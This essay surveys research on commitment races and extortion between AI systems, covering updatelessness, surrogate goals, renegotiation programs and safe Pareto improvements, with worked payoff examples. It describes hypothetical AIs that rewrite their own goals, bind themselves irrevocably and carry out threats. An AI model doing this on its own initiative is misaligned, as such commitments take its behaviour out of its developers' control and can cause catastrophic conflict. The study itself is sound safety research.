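Kokotajlo warns that "first" and "later" refer to each agent's own timeline of learning about the others, not to clock time. An agent yields to the commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses.

For example, if A commits to 60 in January and B, unaware of this, commits to 60 in March, A gains nothing by having committed first. Or suppose that in January A hasn't committed to anything, but works out from B's published design that B will commit to 60 in March. A then does best to settle for 40, even though B hasn't committed yet.

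An AI can therefore do worse by thinking too much about its rivals. If it can predict a rival's demand, it will adapt to that demand, and a rival that foresees this can safely demand 60. An AI known to predict demands before choosing its own will get only 40 from such rivals. It would do better to commit blindly to 60 whenever *p* is below one third, since 60(1 − *p*) is then more than 40. The original threshold was 0.2, so blind commitment is now worthwhile over a wider range of *p*.

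The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* describes AIs that can open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. In Chicken, throwing out your steering wheel is useless if the other driver is blindfolded, so an AI might refuse to look. But refusing to look is also a way of committing first. If B knows that A will demand 60 and can't see B's choice, B does best to demand 40. If both refuse to look, they are back in the original game, where each has to guess what the other will demand.

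Kokotajlo thinks the race is most intense in *acausal* bargaining, where agents never communicate but can predict or simulate one another. Others can then observe an agent's reasoning and act on it, so bluffing is impossible and agents are under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. He isn't sure such bargaining will ever happen, but a delay in ordinary communication is enough for the argument to hold.

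### Delays and promises to back down

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

Suppose that verification takes an hour and that each AI will commit to 60 unless it has already seen the other do so. If each commits at a random moment in a 24-hour day, the chance that they commit within an hour of each other is about 8 per cent. If the race leads both to commit in the first two hours, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Cutting verification to one minute would then lower it to under 2 per cent. Faster verification therefore makes clashes rarer, but whichever AI commits first still gets the larger share.

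One solution is for each AI to demand 60 but promise to back down if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains that an AI might instead keep its demand unconditional because it expects others to see such a promise and exploit it by making high demands.

The promise changes little in this example. If A has promised to back down and B hasn't, B gets 60 and A gets 40. If neither has promised, they clash and both get nothing. If both have promised, suppose they split the 100 equally. These are the same payoffs as in the table for dividing 100, with "promise to back down" in place of "commit to 40". An AI still gains by refusing to promise if it puts the chance of the other also refusing below 0.2.

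More elaborate conditions might work better. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AIs don't have to choose between making a rigid demand and conceding to whoever commits first, because each AI's bargaining program can respond to the contents of the other's. For example, a program might accept an even split with any program that would do the same, and refuse to deal with any other. Two copies of this program would agree to an even split. But if two AIs wrote their programs separately, each program might fail the other's test.

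### Two AIs that both punish bullying

Kokotajlo gives an example of two AIs that aren't trying to exploit anybody. Each thinks briefly about commitment races, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But one counts it as bullying when another agent demands more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give it, and the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* instead. When they meet many years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

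Both solutions are reasonable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of territory and get nothing without a deal. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that split maximizes the product of their shares (50 × 50 = 2,500). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use.

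If A prefers the second solution and B the first, A asks for 67 units and B asks for 50, so each sees the other as trying to take 17 units too many. They disagree about only a sixth of the territory, but each has bound itself to punish the other severely. When they carry out these punishments, they are executing threats, even though both adopted them purely for defence.

Either AI might have prevented this with a little more thought, by deciding to tolerate any demand that some reasonable theory of fairness supports. But a rival could then search for the theory that gave it the largest share, so the AI would also have to decide which theories were reasonable. That takes time, and both AIs have a reason to skip it because they are racing to commit first.

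### Becoming updateless

An agent can also bind itself by becoming updateless, which Kokotajlo says is like making a whole set of commitments at once. The agent fixes how it will respond to every threat and offer it might ever receive, based on what it believed when it made the change, whereas an ordinary commitment covers one matter, such as what share to demand from a particular rival.

This gives consequentialists a strong incentive to become updateless early. Some people argue that an updateless agent doesn't need commitments, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni sets that question aside and treats the decision to be updateless as a commitment. This seems right for commitment races, since rivals respond to the agent's fixed policy whether or not it is called a commitment.

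Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. An AI able to rewrite itself could make such a threat binding similarly early in its development.

Soto's 2024 essay on updatelessness describes the underlying problem as a trade-off. Learning more helps an agent make better decisions, but reacting to what it learns about a rival gives that rival some influence over its behaviour. In the 60/40 game, an AI that settles for 40 whenever it sees a commitment to 60 avoids every clash but encourages rivals to commit. Ignoring such commitments discourages rivals from making them but sometimes leaves the AI with nothing.

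Soto argues that rivals could still influence an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would also depend on what the agent had learned. He sees no simple rule for which facts an agent should ignore, and he expects different agents to ignore different facts.

It is also unclear whether competition favours updateless agents. As Soto notes, an agent that freezes its early beliefs makes a risky bet on them. It gains a lot if its rivals are timid but may suffer disastrous clashes if they aren't. An agent that keeps learning avoids that bet and might survive longer, but others might exploit it until it had little left. Soto thinks it less likely than not that superintelligences will converge on the same approach and easily avoid commitment races.

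Soto's essay gives good reason to reject the claim that updatelessness by itself prevents conflict. It doesn't show that conflict is likely, since, as Soto acknowledges, capable agents might still find rules that work well in most cases they meet.

### Keeping an open mind

An agent that commits early may do so before thinking of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of a possibility that would have changed its original policy. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its original policy. An *open-minded* agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability.

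In a game of Chicken, Alice plays against a driver who can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is never to swerve, a normal driver will predict this and get out of her way, so Alice adopts that policy and expects to get 0.

The other driver then doesn't swerve. Alice considers for the first time that some drivers might be "crazy", meaning that they never swerve whatever her policy is. If she should have given meeting one a probability of *c*, her policy of never swerving was worth −10*c*, and a policy of swerving when the other driver doesn't was worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *c* is above 10 per cent. If *c* is 30 per cent, she loses 1 on average with this policy instead of 3.

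But a normal driver can exploit this. They predict that Alice will swerve once she thinks of a crazy driver, so they put the idea in her head and refuse to swerve. Alice loses 1 against a normal driver who would have swerved for a closed-minded opponent.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that now seems best from its starting point and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They consider a compromise where the agent keeps an open mind unless that would make it exploitable, but they think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. They prefer the version Alice follows in the example.

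The proposal leaves open how an agent should set the probability of something it has only just thought of, and a rival could choose which possibilities to bring to the agent's attention. The proposal also wouldn't prevent the clash in the 60/40 example, where each AI had already given a probability of 0.1 to the other committing to 60. When they discover the clash, neither has thought of anything new, so an open-minded AI would have no reason to change its policy.

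The race may also discourage AIs from keeping an open mind. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An AI might therefore close its mind for the same reason it would commit early, to influence its rivals. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, lists a 2024 defence of the open-minded approach by the decision theorist Abram Demski.

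### Wouldn't capable systems see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that an AI may commit before it becomes highly capable. A highly capable AI should see the danger of two blind demands for 60, since anyone who reads about the 60/40 game can. But the incentive is to commit early, so the system that makes the commitment may know much less than the one that later has to honour it. Even an early system wiser than we are could make mistakes that we haven't anticipated.

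This reply is strongest for systems that learn to make binding commitments before they learn to bargain well. An AI that already understands commitment races also has a reason to wait, because a permanent commitment rules out every other option it might later want. However, DiGiovanni thinks people are too confident in the usual arguments that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict, as he writes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

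The race to commit first also depends on rivals giving in. An agent that refuses unfair demands because of how they came about isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. Suppose nobody else commits to 60, but some rivals refuse any demand above 50. Once more than one rival in six refuses, committing to 60 gains less on average than demanding 50, because 60 × 5/6 is 50. A fairly small share of such agents could therefore remove the incentive to race over resources.

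Extortion is harder to discourage. In the running example, more than ten targets in eleven must refuse before threats stop being worthwhile. In both cases, refusals deter only agents that know about them before committing.

A related objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it's too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. A system could reason badly about this unusual problem and still be very good at acquiring power.

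### Why don't people race like this?

People seldom make brutal threats, which might make commitment races seem unlikely. Kokotajlo replies in part that AI systems may have less reason than people to refuse to give in to threats. People refuse partly because others will take advantage of them if they look weak. An AI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would do so, and would then have less reason to protect its reputation.

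He also says that matching the human record isn't enough, because we want AI systems to be less prone to such conflicts than people are. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how often AI systems would race to commit first. The human record is still relevant, since societies have developed norms and institutions that discourage extortion, and AI systems might adopt or improve on them. It is least informative about the first AI systems that can bind themselves permanently, because no person has been able to do that.

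### Is the race a technical problem with an easy solution?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need to hurry to commit. The post accepts that an agent should commit before it reads its rivals' commitments. But the agent can choose when to read them, so it can think as long as it likes first. The only other deadline is when its deliberations become too complicated for rivals to simulate.

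The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two blind demands overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment increases the other side's shortfall and so triggers more punishment, but the shares settle at 47 per cent each, so a small overlap causes only a small loss.

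The second punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, a rival could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30. If it met someone who asked for 51, it would still keep 49, about as much as it could have got with a modest demand. With the second punishment, it would keep only 38.5 if its own response only cuts the other side down to 30.

In the 60/40 example, two AIs that both demand 60 would get 20 each under the same rule, instead of nothing. But because a clash is now less harmful, demanding 60 is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1/3, up from 1/5. The rule prevents the worst outcome but could make clashes more common, and it helps only if both sides adopt it before they meet.

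The author soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. The solution depends on each side finishing its deliberations without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other's threats could influence it. This condition is hard to meet, because an agent can hardly choose a sensible demand without thinking about who might receive it.

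Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post compares an agent that can no longer negotiate to a rock with an ultimatum. Suppose you refuse to yield to such rocks, except those that became rocks without foreseeing that you would make this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it saves you from some clashes and can't have encouraged rocks that didn't know about it. But if everyone reasons this way, becoming a rock benefits any agent that doesn't realize it will benefit, and the race to commit first may start again.

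The author still thinks that graduated punishments could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer claims that avoiding the race is easy. The post's point about deadlines still partly holds. An AI that can control what it learns has more time than the image of a race suggests, though it has less if its rivals are nearby, broadcast their commitments and can act on the world while it deliberates.

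### What this implies about timing

If Kokotajlo is right, the most dangerous period begins when AI systems can make binding commitments that others believe, and lasts until they can bargain competently. It would help if systems learned to bargain competently before they could make such commitments. Developers could also discourage early systems from making irrevocable commitments, or have them study bargaining in general before they try to predict what particular rivals will demand.

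But waiting isn't always safe. An AI that visibly postpones its commitments may face rivals that have already made theirs. In the example, an AI in this position gets 40 instead of 50. That is a small loss for avoiding a clash, but a developer might not accept it when control of a large part of the future is at stake. DiGiovanni wants research to favour commitments that help agents cooperate, but suspects that the broad dynamics of commitment races are hard to influence reliably.

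In a note added in September 2020, Kokotajlo called this one of the most important things to think about, and he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining proved more important than giving AI the right values. But he gives no probability for a disastrous race. An estimate would depend on how much AI systems gain by committing first, how quickly they can verify one another's commitments, and how many would commit without knowing what their rivals had done. Small differences in these numbers can change the outcome. In the 60/40 example, two AIs that each put *p* at 0.25 share the 100 equally, while two that put it at 0.15 get nothing.

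## Making carried-out threats less harmful

Threats may be carried out even when both sides are careful, because each can commit before it learns what the other has done. Some researchers therefore look for ways to make carried-out threats less harmful instead of trying to prevent them all. The agents would bargain exactly as before, but a milder outcome would replace the worst one.

### Surrogate goals

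A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of the agent's real goals. The agent protects it just as firmly, but carrying out a threat against it does no real harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017.

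In Baumann's example, Alice guards against Bob's threat to kill her by changing her own goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

The same change works in the running example. A *default threat* is a threat against what the target's side really values, and a *surrogate threat* is an equally costly threat against the surrogate goal. Suppose the target yields to either kind half the time.

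| Average per threat | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Target's loss from concessions | 5 | 5 |
| Target's loss from executed threats, by its original goals | 15 | 0 |

The threatener expects to do equally well in both columns, so it has no reason to object. The target still expects to lose 15 from carried-out threats as measured by its new goals, so it yields as often as before, but those threats now do no harm to its original goals.

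The target still loses whatever it concedes. After a hundred such threats it will have handed over 500, and the threatener can use these gains to cause other harm. Baumann accepts this limit and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

One such defence is to refuse most threats. In the earlier example, a target that yielded just under one time in eleven lost about 282 when ten threateners committed themselves without foreseeing its policy. If those ten had aimed at a surrogate goal, the target would have lost only about 9 as measured by its original goals, all of it in concessions. But a surrogate goal works only if the threateners learn of it before they choose what to threaten. A threatener that has already bound itself to a default threat will carry out that threat.

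### What a surrogate goal needs

**Equal concern.** The target has to yield to surrogate threats as often as to default ones. Suppose a concession transfers 10 from the target to the threatener, and the threatener loses 1 if it carries out a threat. If the target yields to half of all default threats but only 40 per cent of surrogate threats, the threatener expects to gain 4.5 from a default threat and 3.4 from a surrogate one, so it will threaten what the target really values. If the target yields to 60 per cent of surrogate threats, the threatener will choose those, but the target's average loss from concessions rises from 5 to 6.

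The target may not need to change its values to achieve this. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a policy of conceding to surrogate threats at the same rate as ordinary threats is enough. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make language models do roughly this.

The surrogate goal should also be separate from the real ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, Bob could target both goals with a single death threat. Even with separate goals, he might threaten both to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests a goal without an upper limit, such as one where a bigger sphere is worse. A threatener that wants more pressure can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of targeting the real goals too.

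Carrying out the surrogate threat should cost the threatener about as much as carrying out the default threat. If making the sphere cost 3 instead of 1, a surrogate threat would bring in only 3.5 on average, and the threatener would prefer the default threat. If the sphere cost nothing, the threatener would choose the surrogate threat, but making threats would then be profitable however rarely the target gave in. Ideally, the surrogate threat costs very slightly less than the default.

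This balance is hard to maintain. Better mining technology could make platinum cheap, or a boom in demand could make it scarce, and different threateners face different costs. Baumann suggests choosing the surrogate goal by a rule that adjusts to circumstances, so that the surrogate becomes harder to attack whenever the real goal does.

**Credibility.** The threatener has to believe that the target cares about the surrogate goal. If it suspects a trick, it will make the default threat instead. Once Alice has changed her goals, she would also rather keep the sphere secret, because Bob can't threaten her with it if he doesn't know about it, so announcing the change is easier before she makes it. AI systems might avoid the problem if others can inspect their goals, or if developers build in the surrogate goal from the start.

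Alice shouldn't act on her concern about platinum spheres outside of threats, for example by wasting money on monitoring the platinum market. A sphere of the exact size she cares about almost never occurs by accident, so she can usually ignore that possibility. She could also care only about spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognize threats.

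The last two requirements conflict. Baumann observes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people mostly infer an agent's values from what it does. An agent that works hard to stay alive clearly wants to live, but an agent with a surrogate goal about platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them if it never acts on that goal. It could convince others by spending some resources on the surrogate goal, but that would leave fewer for its real goals. The conflict would disappear if others could read the agent's goals directly, which is one reason surrogate goals suit AI systems better than people.

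### Keeping the goal, and sharing it

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and concluded that it fails because the changed agent would want to change itself again. Alice now really cares about the sphere, so she has a reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to deflect threats involving it, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could commit herself to making no further changes, for example by valuing her new goals for their own sake. But if she rules out all changes, she might later discover a good reason for one. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would treat threats involving the sphere as seriously as death threats if that were the best policy.

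Surrogate goals are more complicated to use when a threat has several targets. If three AI systems care about the same group of people, a threat against those people puts pressure on all three. If each system has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one system, so a threatener may still prefer to threaten the people. The systems could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but each might prefer an unusual one that fewer threateners would aim at. Baumann thinks that systems whose real goals overlap should have surrogate goals that overlap to the same degree. He calls this a difficult coordination problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

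### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version of the idea. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, or even on what would have happened without the change.

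In the formal definition that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give, each player has a representative that plays on its behalf. Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a modified game that the players could tell their representatives to play instead. Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ, and **u** lists what an outcome is worth to each of the original players. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

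**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. The representatives may be maximizing something else in Γˢ, but the test always uses the original players' values.

The paper's main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can send its army or only its leader. A country that sends its army can invade one that sends only its leader, so both will send their armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

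Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it considers wiser than itself, but even wise commissions may both make the demand. The parliaments can't easily agree on a split beforehand either, because if each expects its own commission to win the whole desert, no division will satisfy both.

Both parliaments tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with Aliceland's listed first.

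| Choices | Value with armies | Value the commissions must assume without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −8, −8 | −8, −8 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have shared the desert or given it to one side, they still do. If they would have started a war, the two leaders have a harmless dispute instead. Neither country can end up worse off, and nobody has to predict what the commissions will do.

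Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. First, representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing the worse option doesn't change how they play. We can therefore ignore the unarmed options in the original game, because arming is always better. Second, representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

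The second assumption is plausible if each parliament pays its commission according to the third column, or if an AI really has the corresponding goal. It is much less plausible for a commission that has only been told to pretend, because its members know there will be no war.

Each instruction also has to depend on the other. If Aliceland told its commission to leave the army at home whatever Bobbesia did, Bobbesia could send its own army and take the desert. A surrogate goal comes closer to what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral SPI, where only one player changes its representative's instructions. The threatener doesn't have to promise anything, because the surrogate threat takes slightly fewer resources and is therefore already its best choice.

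### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that act through computer programs and can read one another's code. Their proposal is to add a second stage to whatever program an agent would have used anyway. In simplified form, the new program is:

```
if the other program can also renegotiate:
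    find the outcome the two original programs would reach
    if both sides would replace it with the same better outcome:
        play this side's part in the better outcome
    else:
        play this side's part in the original outcome
else:
    run the original program against the other program
```

"Better" means that neither side is worse off and at least one gains. An agent can use any original program here, including one that makes an extreme demand and never backs down.

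In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing. Each assistant expects the other to give way, so each insists on its own user's favourite slot and the meeting falls through. If both assistants can renegotiate, they could switch to the third slot, and each user would get 1.

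The two programs might still propose different replacements. For example, one user might want to replace the failed meeting with the first slot and the other with the second, which would repeat the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other.

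The two sides have to settle on a shared rule, much as two people have to settle on a language. They have no reason to fight over which one, because each can adjust its own set to get the same result under a different rule.

Each program also chooses its set after reading the other's rule for choosing sets, which prevents a modest fallback from replacing a better deal. For instance, the first user's program can offer the third slot only to opponents that would otherwise leave both users with nothing.

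DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each agent does at least as well, by its own judgment, if it adds certain fallback outcomes to its set. If both agents do this, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any *efficient* outcome, one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, each user would then get at least 1, which is what a user gets by giving in to the other's favourite slot.

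An agent has little reason to fear making this offer. When the two sides would otherwise have clashed, the fallback gives the opponent no more than conceding would have, so the opponent gains nothing by holding out for it.

The guaranteed payoff depends on what the two sides can demand. In the earlier game, where two AIs could demand only 60 or 40 out of 100, the lowest payoff either can get in an efficient outcome is 40, so two AIs that both demanded 60 would each get at least 40 instead of nothing. If they could divide the 100 in any way, one efficient outcome would give an AI nothing, and the guarantee would fall to 0. They would still avoid the punishments that left each AI at −100 after a clash.

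In the running example, a refusal now leaves the threatener at −1 and the target at −30. It would instead leave them with at least 0 and −10, respectively. The target could achieve this by destroying what it would otherwise have handed over, which would cause it the same loss as yielding without making anyone suffer.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each side can read the other's program exactly, knows the other's payoffs, and submits its own program without first seeing the other's.
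- Agents choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.
- Each agent is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these fallback outcomes to its set.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents may respond to simple signs of what an opponent is like, to avoid being manipulated if they look too closely. They might then demand more from any opponent that renegotiates. An opponent with a guaranteed fallback also has less to lose by being stubborn in the renegotiation. The researchers think a more carefully conditioned offer would solve this second problem, but they haven't yet confirmed it formally.

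### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation both require others to see how an AI makes its decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead look for safe Pareto improvements that use promises about behaviour. Other players or an outside observer can check these promises by watching what the AI does, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them.

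In one example, two countries dispute a seaway opened up by melting ice. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, each gets a payoff of −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2. The countries could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default neither does, because a country that does this alone provokes international outrage and loses 10.

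Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper instead of playing this game directly, and then both turn their papers over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a *token game*. The countries agree beforehand what they will do after each result, sometimes with the help of a public random draw.

| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
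| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same strategic reasons for each choice as before. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.) If only the first country writes "navy", for example, the countries draw lots for control of the whole seaway. The first country wins with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third. The winner gets 8 and the other gets −1, so on average the first country gets 5 and the second gets 2.

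The token game makes war less likely here but doesn't eliminate it. One way to produce −4 is a random draw in which the countries fight half the time and share the disputed part otherwise. This would halve the chance of war after both write "navy", but the countries would have to keep their promise to fight if they drew that outcome. For threats of astronomical suffering, halving the risk would be a huge gain but would still leave a great deal of harm.

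The paper covers two other kinds of promise. In the first, *disarmament*, players promise not to take certain actions. In large games, it can be extremely hard to find out whether any disarmament would be an SPI. In the second, all players credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to respond to it in an agreed way. This second kind is more powerful, and with it an SPI exists whenever the players might otherwise reach an outcome that all of them could improve on. But to reveal what they would have done, players must again let others see how they decide.

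Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to token games. In their most interesting scheme, the players can pay an outsider. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, a crash leaves each driver at −9, and every other outcome is worth a combined 6. The drivers play with tokens and agree that if both choose "dare", they will take one of the good outcomes and pay the outsider 24. After a transfer between themselves, each ends at −9, as if they had crashed.

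The drivers sell the right to this payment before they play, and share the price. If the outsider expects each driver to choose "dare" one time in six, it expects both to do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. Together the drivers gain this amount, and they never crash.

In a conflict between AIs, both sides would pay a third party instead of causing suffering. But they must be able to pay very large amounts, and must value what they pay as highly as the harm it replaces. The third party also profits from a conflict, so it has a reason to provoke one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule this out by assuming that the third party can't influence the game.

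They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Payments made SPIs available much more often but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. We can't infer from random games how often SPIs would be available in real extortion, where one side's losses can be far larger than the other's gains.

### When would each side accept?

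A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everybody better off if their strategies stay the same, but expecting an SPI may change those strategies. Just as people with fire insurance may be less careful with candles, an AI that expects protection from the worst outcome may make larger demands.

In the 60/40 game with punishments, a clash leaves each AI at −100. An AI that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will commit to 60 does best by committing to 40. If both reason this way, each gets 50. If both instead expect renegotiation to turn a clash into 40 each, demanding 60 gives an AI 60 if the other demands 40, and 40 if the other demands 60. Demanding 40 gives it 50 and 40 respectively. Demanding 60 is now never worse and sometimes better, so both demand 60 and get 40 each, 10 less than without the SPI.

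An AI may refuse to join a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it foresees that joining would encourage the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join only if it would not, and proposes two working definitions of this condition, which it may revise.

*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* means that an agent's demands don't depend on whether it expected the other side to take part.

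Suppose a developer trains its AI to demand 60 from everybody because it expects SPIs to become common. Without that expectation, it would have trained the AI to demand 50. The AI satisfies participation independence because it demands the same amount from participants and non-participants. However, it fails foreknowledge independence, since the developer's expectation of SPIs raised the demand before any bargaining began. The renegotiation programs in the 2024 paper can satisfy participation independence, but that alone doesn't stop their designers from choosing more aggressive original programs.

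It is unclear which condition other agents would insist on. Foreknowledge independence is much harder to satisfy because it covers every earlier decision that affects how an AI bargains, including decisions about its training.

It also gives a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. Suppose a target plans to adopt a surrogate goal next year but chooses its policy on threats today. Under its current goals, next year's surrogate threats are harmless, so it may as well commit to refusing all of them. Threateners will then keep threatening what it really values. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, refusing a surrogate threat means a loss of 30 under its new goals, and it has the same reasons to yield as before.

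Baumann gives another reason to adopt a surrogate goal before other defences. Some defences, such as a firm commitment never to give in, leave threateners worse off, so threateners may punish agents that adopt them to discourage others. If the agent already has a surrogate goal, the punishment would target that goal instead of its real ones.

A surrogate goal that leaves threateners' prospects unchanged doesn't provoke this response, so adopting one early is less dangerous than committing early to a demand. But developers who have never heard of the idea could easily get the order wrong, or forbid goal changes altogether.

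### Private information about costs

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raises the problem that the target may not know exactly how much the threatener loses by carrying out each threat. Suppose every threatener loses 1 by carrying out a default threat, while half of them lose 0.8 by carrying out a surrogate threat and the rest lose 1.2. The second group will still make default threats. If the target yields half the time, it loses an average of 7.5 per threat from carried-out threats, measured by its original goals, instead of 0.

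The target could choose a surrogate goal that threateners lose less by attacking, with losses of 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Every threatener would then prefer the surrogate threat, but extortion would also become more attractive. For the first group, surrogate threats are worth making if about one in twenty-one succeeds, compared with one in eleven for default threats.

The target may also have to make larger concessions. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses the Nash bargaining solution to estimate how much larger. If the two sides negotiate over the size of the concession, and the target is certain that the threatener will carry out the threat if refused, the concession is half the difference between the target's loss and the threatener's loss from carrying it out. With a default threat this is (30 − 1)/2 = 14.5. With a surrogate threat, from which the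 threatener loses 0.5, it is (30 − 0.5)/2 = 14.75.

The increase is small because the threatener's cost is so much smaller than the target's. Encouraging more threats is probably the greater danger, and it grows with the target's uncertainty about what threats cost. For an agent mainly worried about suffering, it may still be good to trade extra concessions for fewer executed default threats.

### Would protection change the whole game?

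The AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argues that the usual examples are framed unrealistically because they begin with two agents already in a dispute and ask only whether an SPI would help them. He thinks the answer also depends on whether the agents will meet again, what they know about each other, and whether they have had time to adapt to the existence of SPIs. Once agents expect milder conflicts, they have reasons to ignore threats they would once have taken seriously and to make threats they wouldn't have dared to make before.

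Suppose many owners use AI systems with surrogate goals, and each system yields to half of the surrogate threats it receives. A system that ignores these threats makes no concessions and loses nothing its owner cares about. If owners copy the systems that serve them best, real concern for the surrogate goal will gradually disappear. Threateners will notice and go back to default threats.

Kovařík expects surrogate goals and SPIs to let agents do roughly what they could already do with contracts and some transparency. He doubts that working out the details would prevent most executed threats, but he still thinks the research is worthwhile because SPIs will work in some settings.

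The independence conditions are a partial reply, since an agent that meets them bargains as it would have without protection. They don't explain why owners would keep such agents or why the agents would survive competition. For such agents to last, they would have to hold their surrogate goals permanently, and others would have to be able to check that they still did. This seems more achievable among a few powerful AI systems that can inspect one another than in a large market where owners replace their systems every few months.

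### Why choose the SPI over everything else?

Oesterheld himself has pointed out that showing an SPI is better than the default strategies doesn't show that an agent should choose it, because some third strategy might be better still. In the Demand Game, Aliceland compares the SPI with letting its commission play the original game, but it could also order the commission to demand the desert whatever happens. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down, it expects a payoff of 2 from this order. Under the SPI, its commission might decide to refrain and leave it with 0 or 1.

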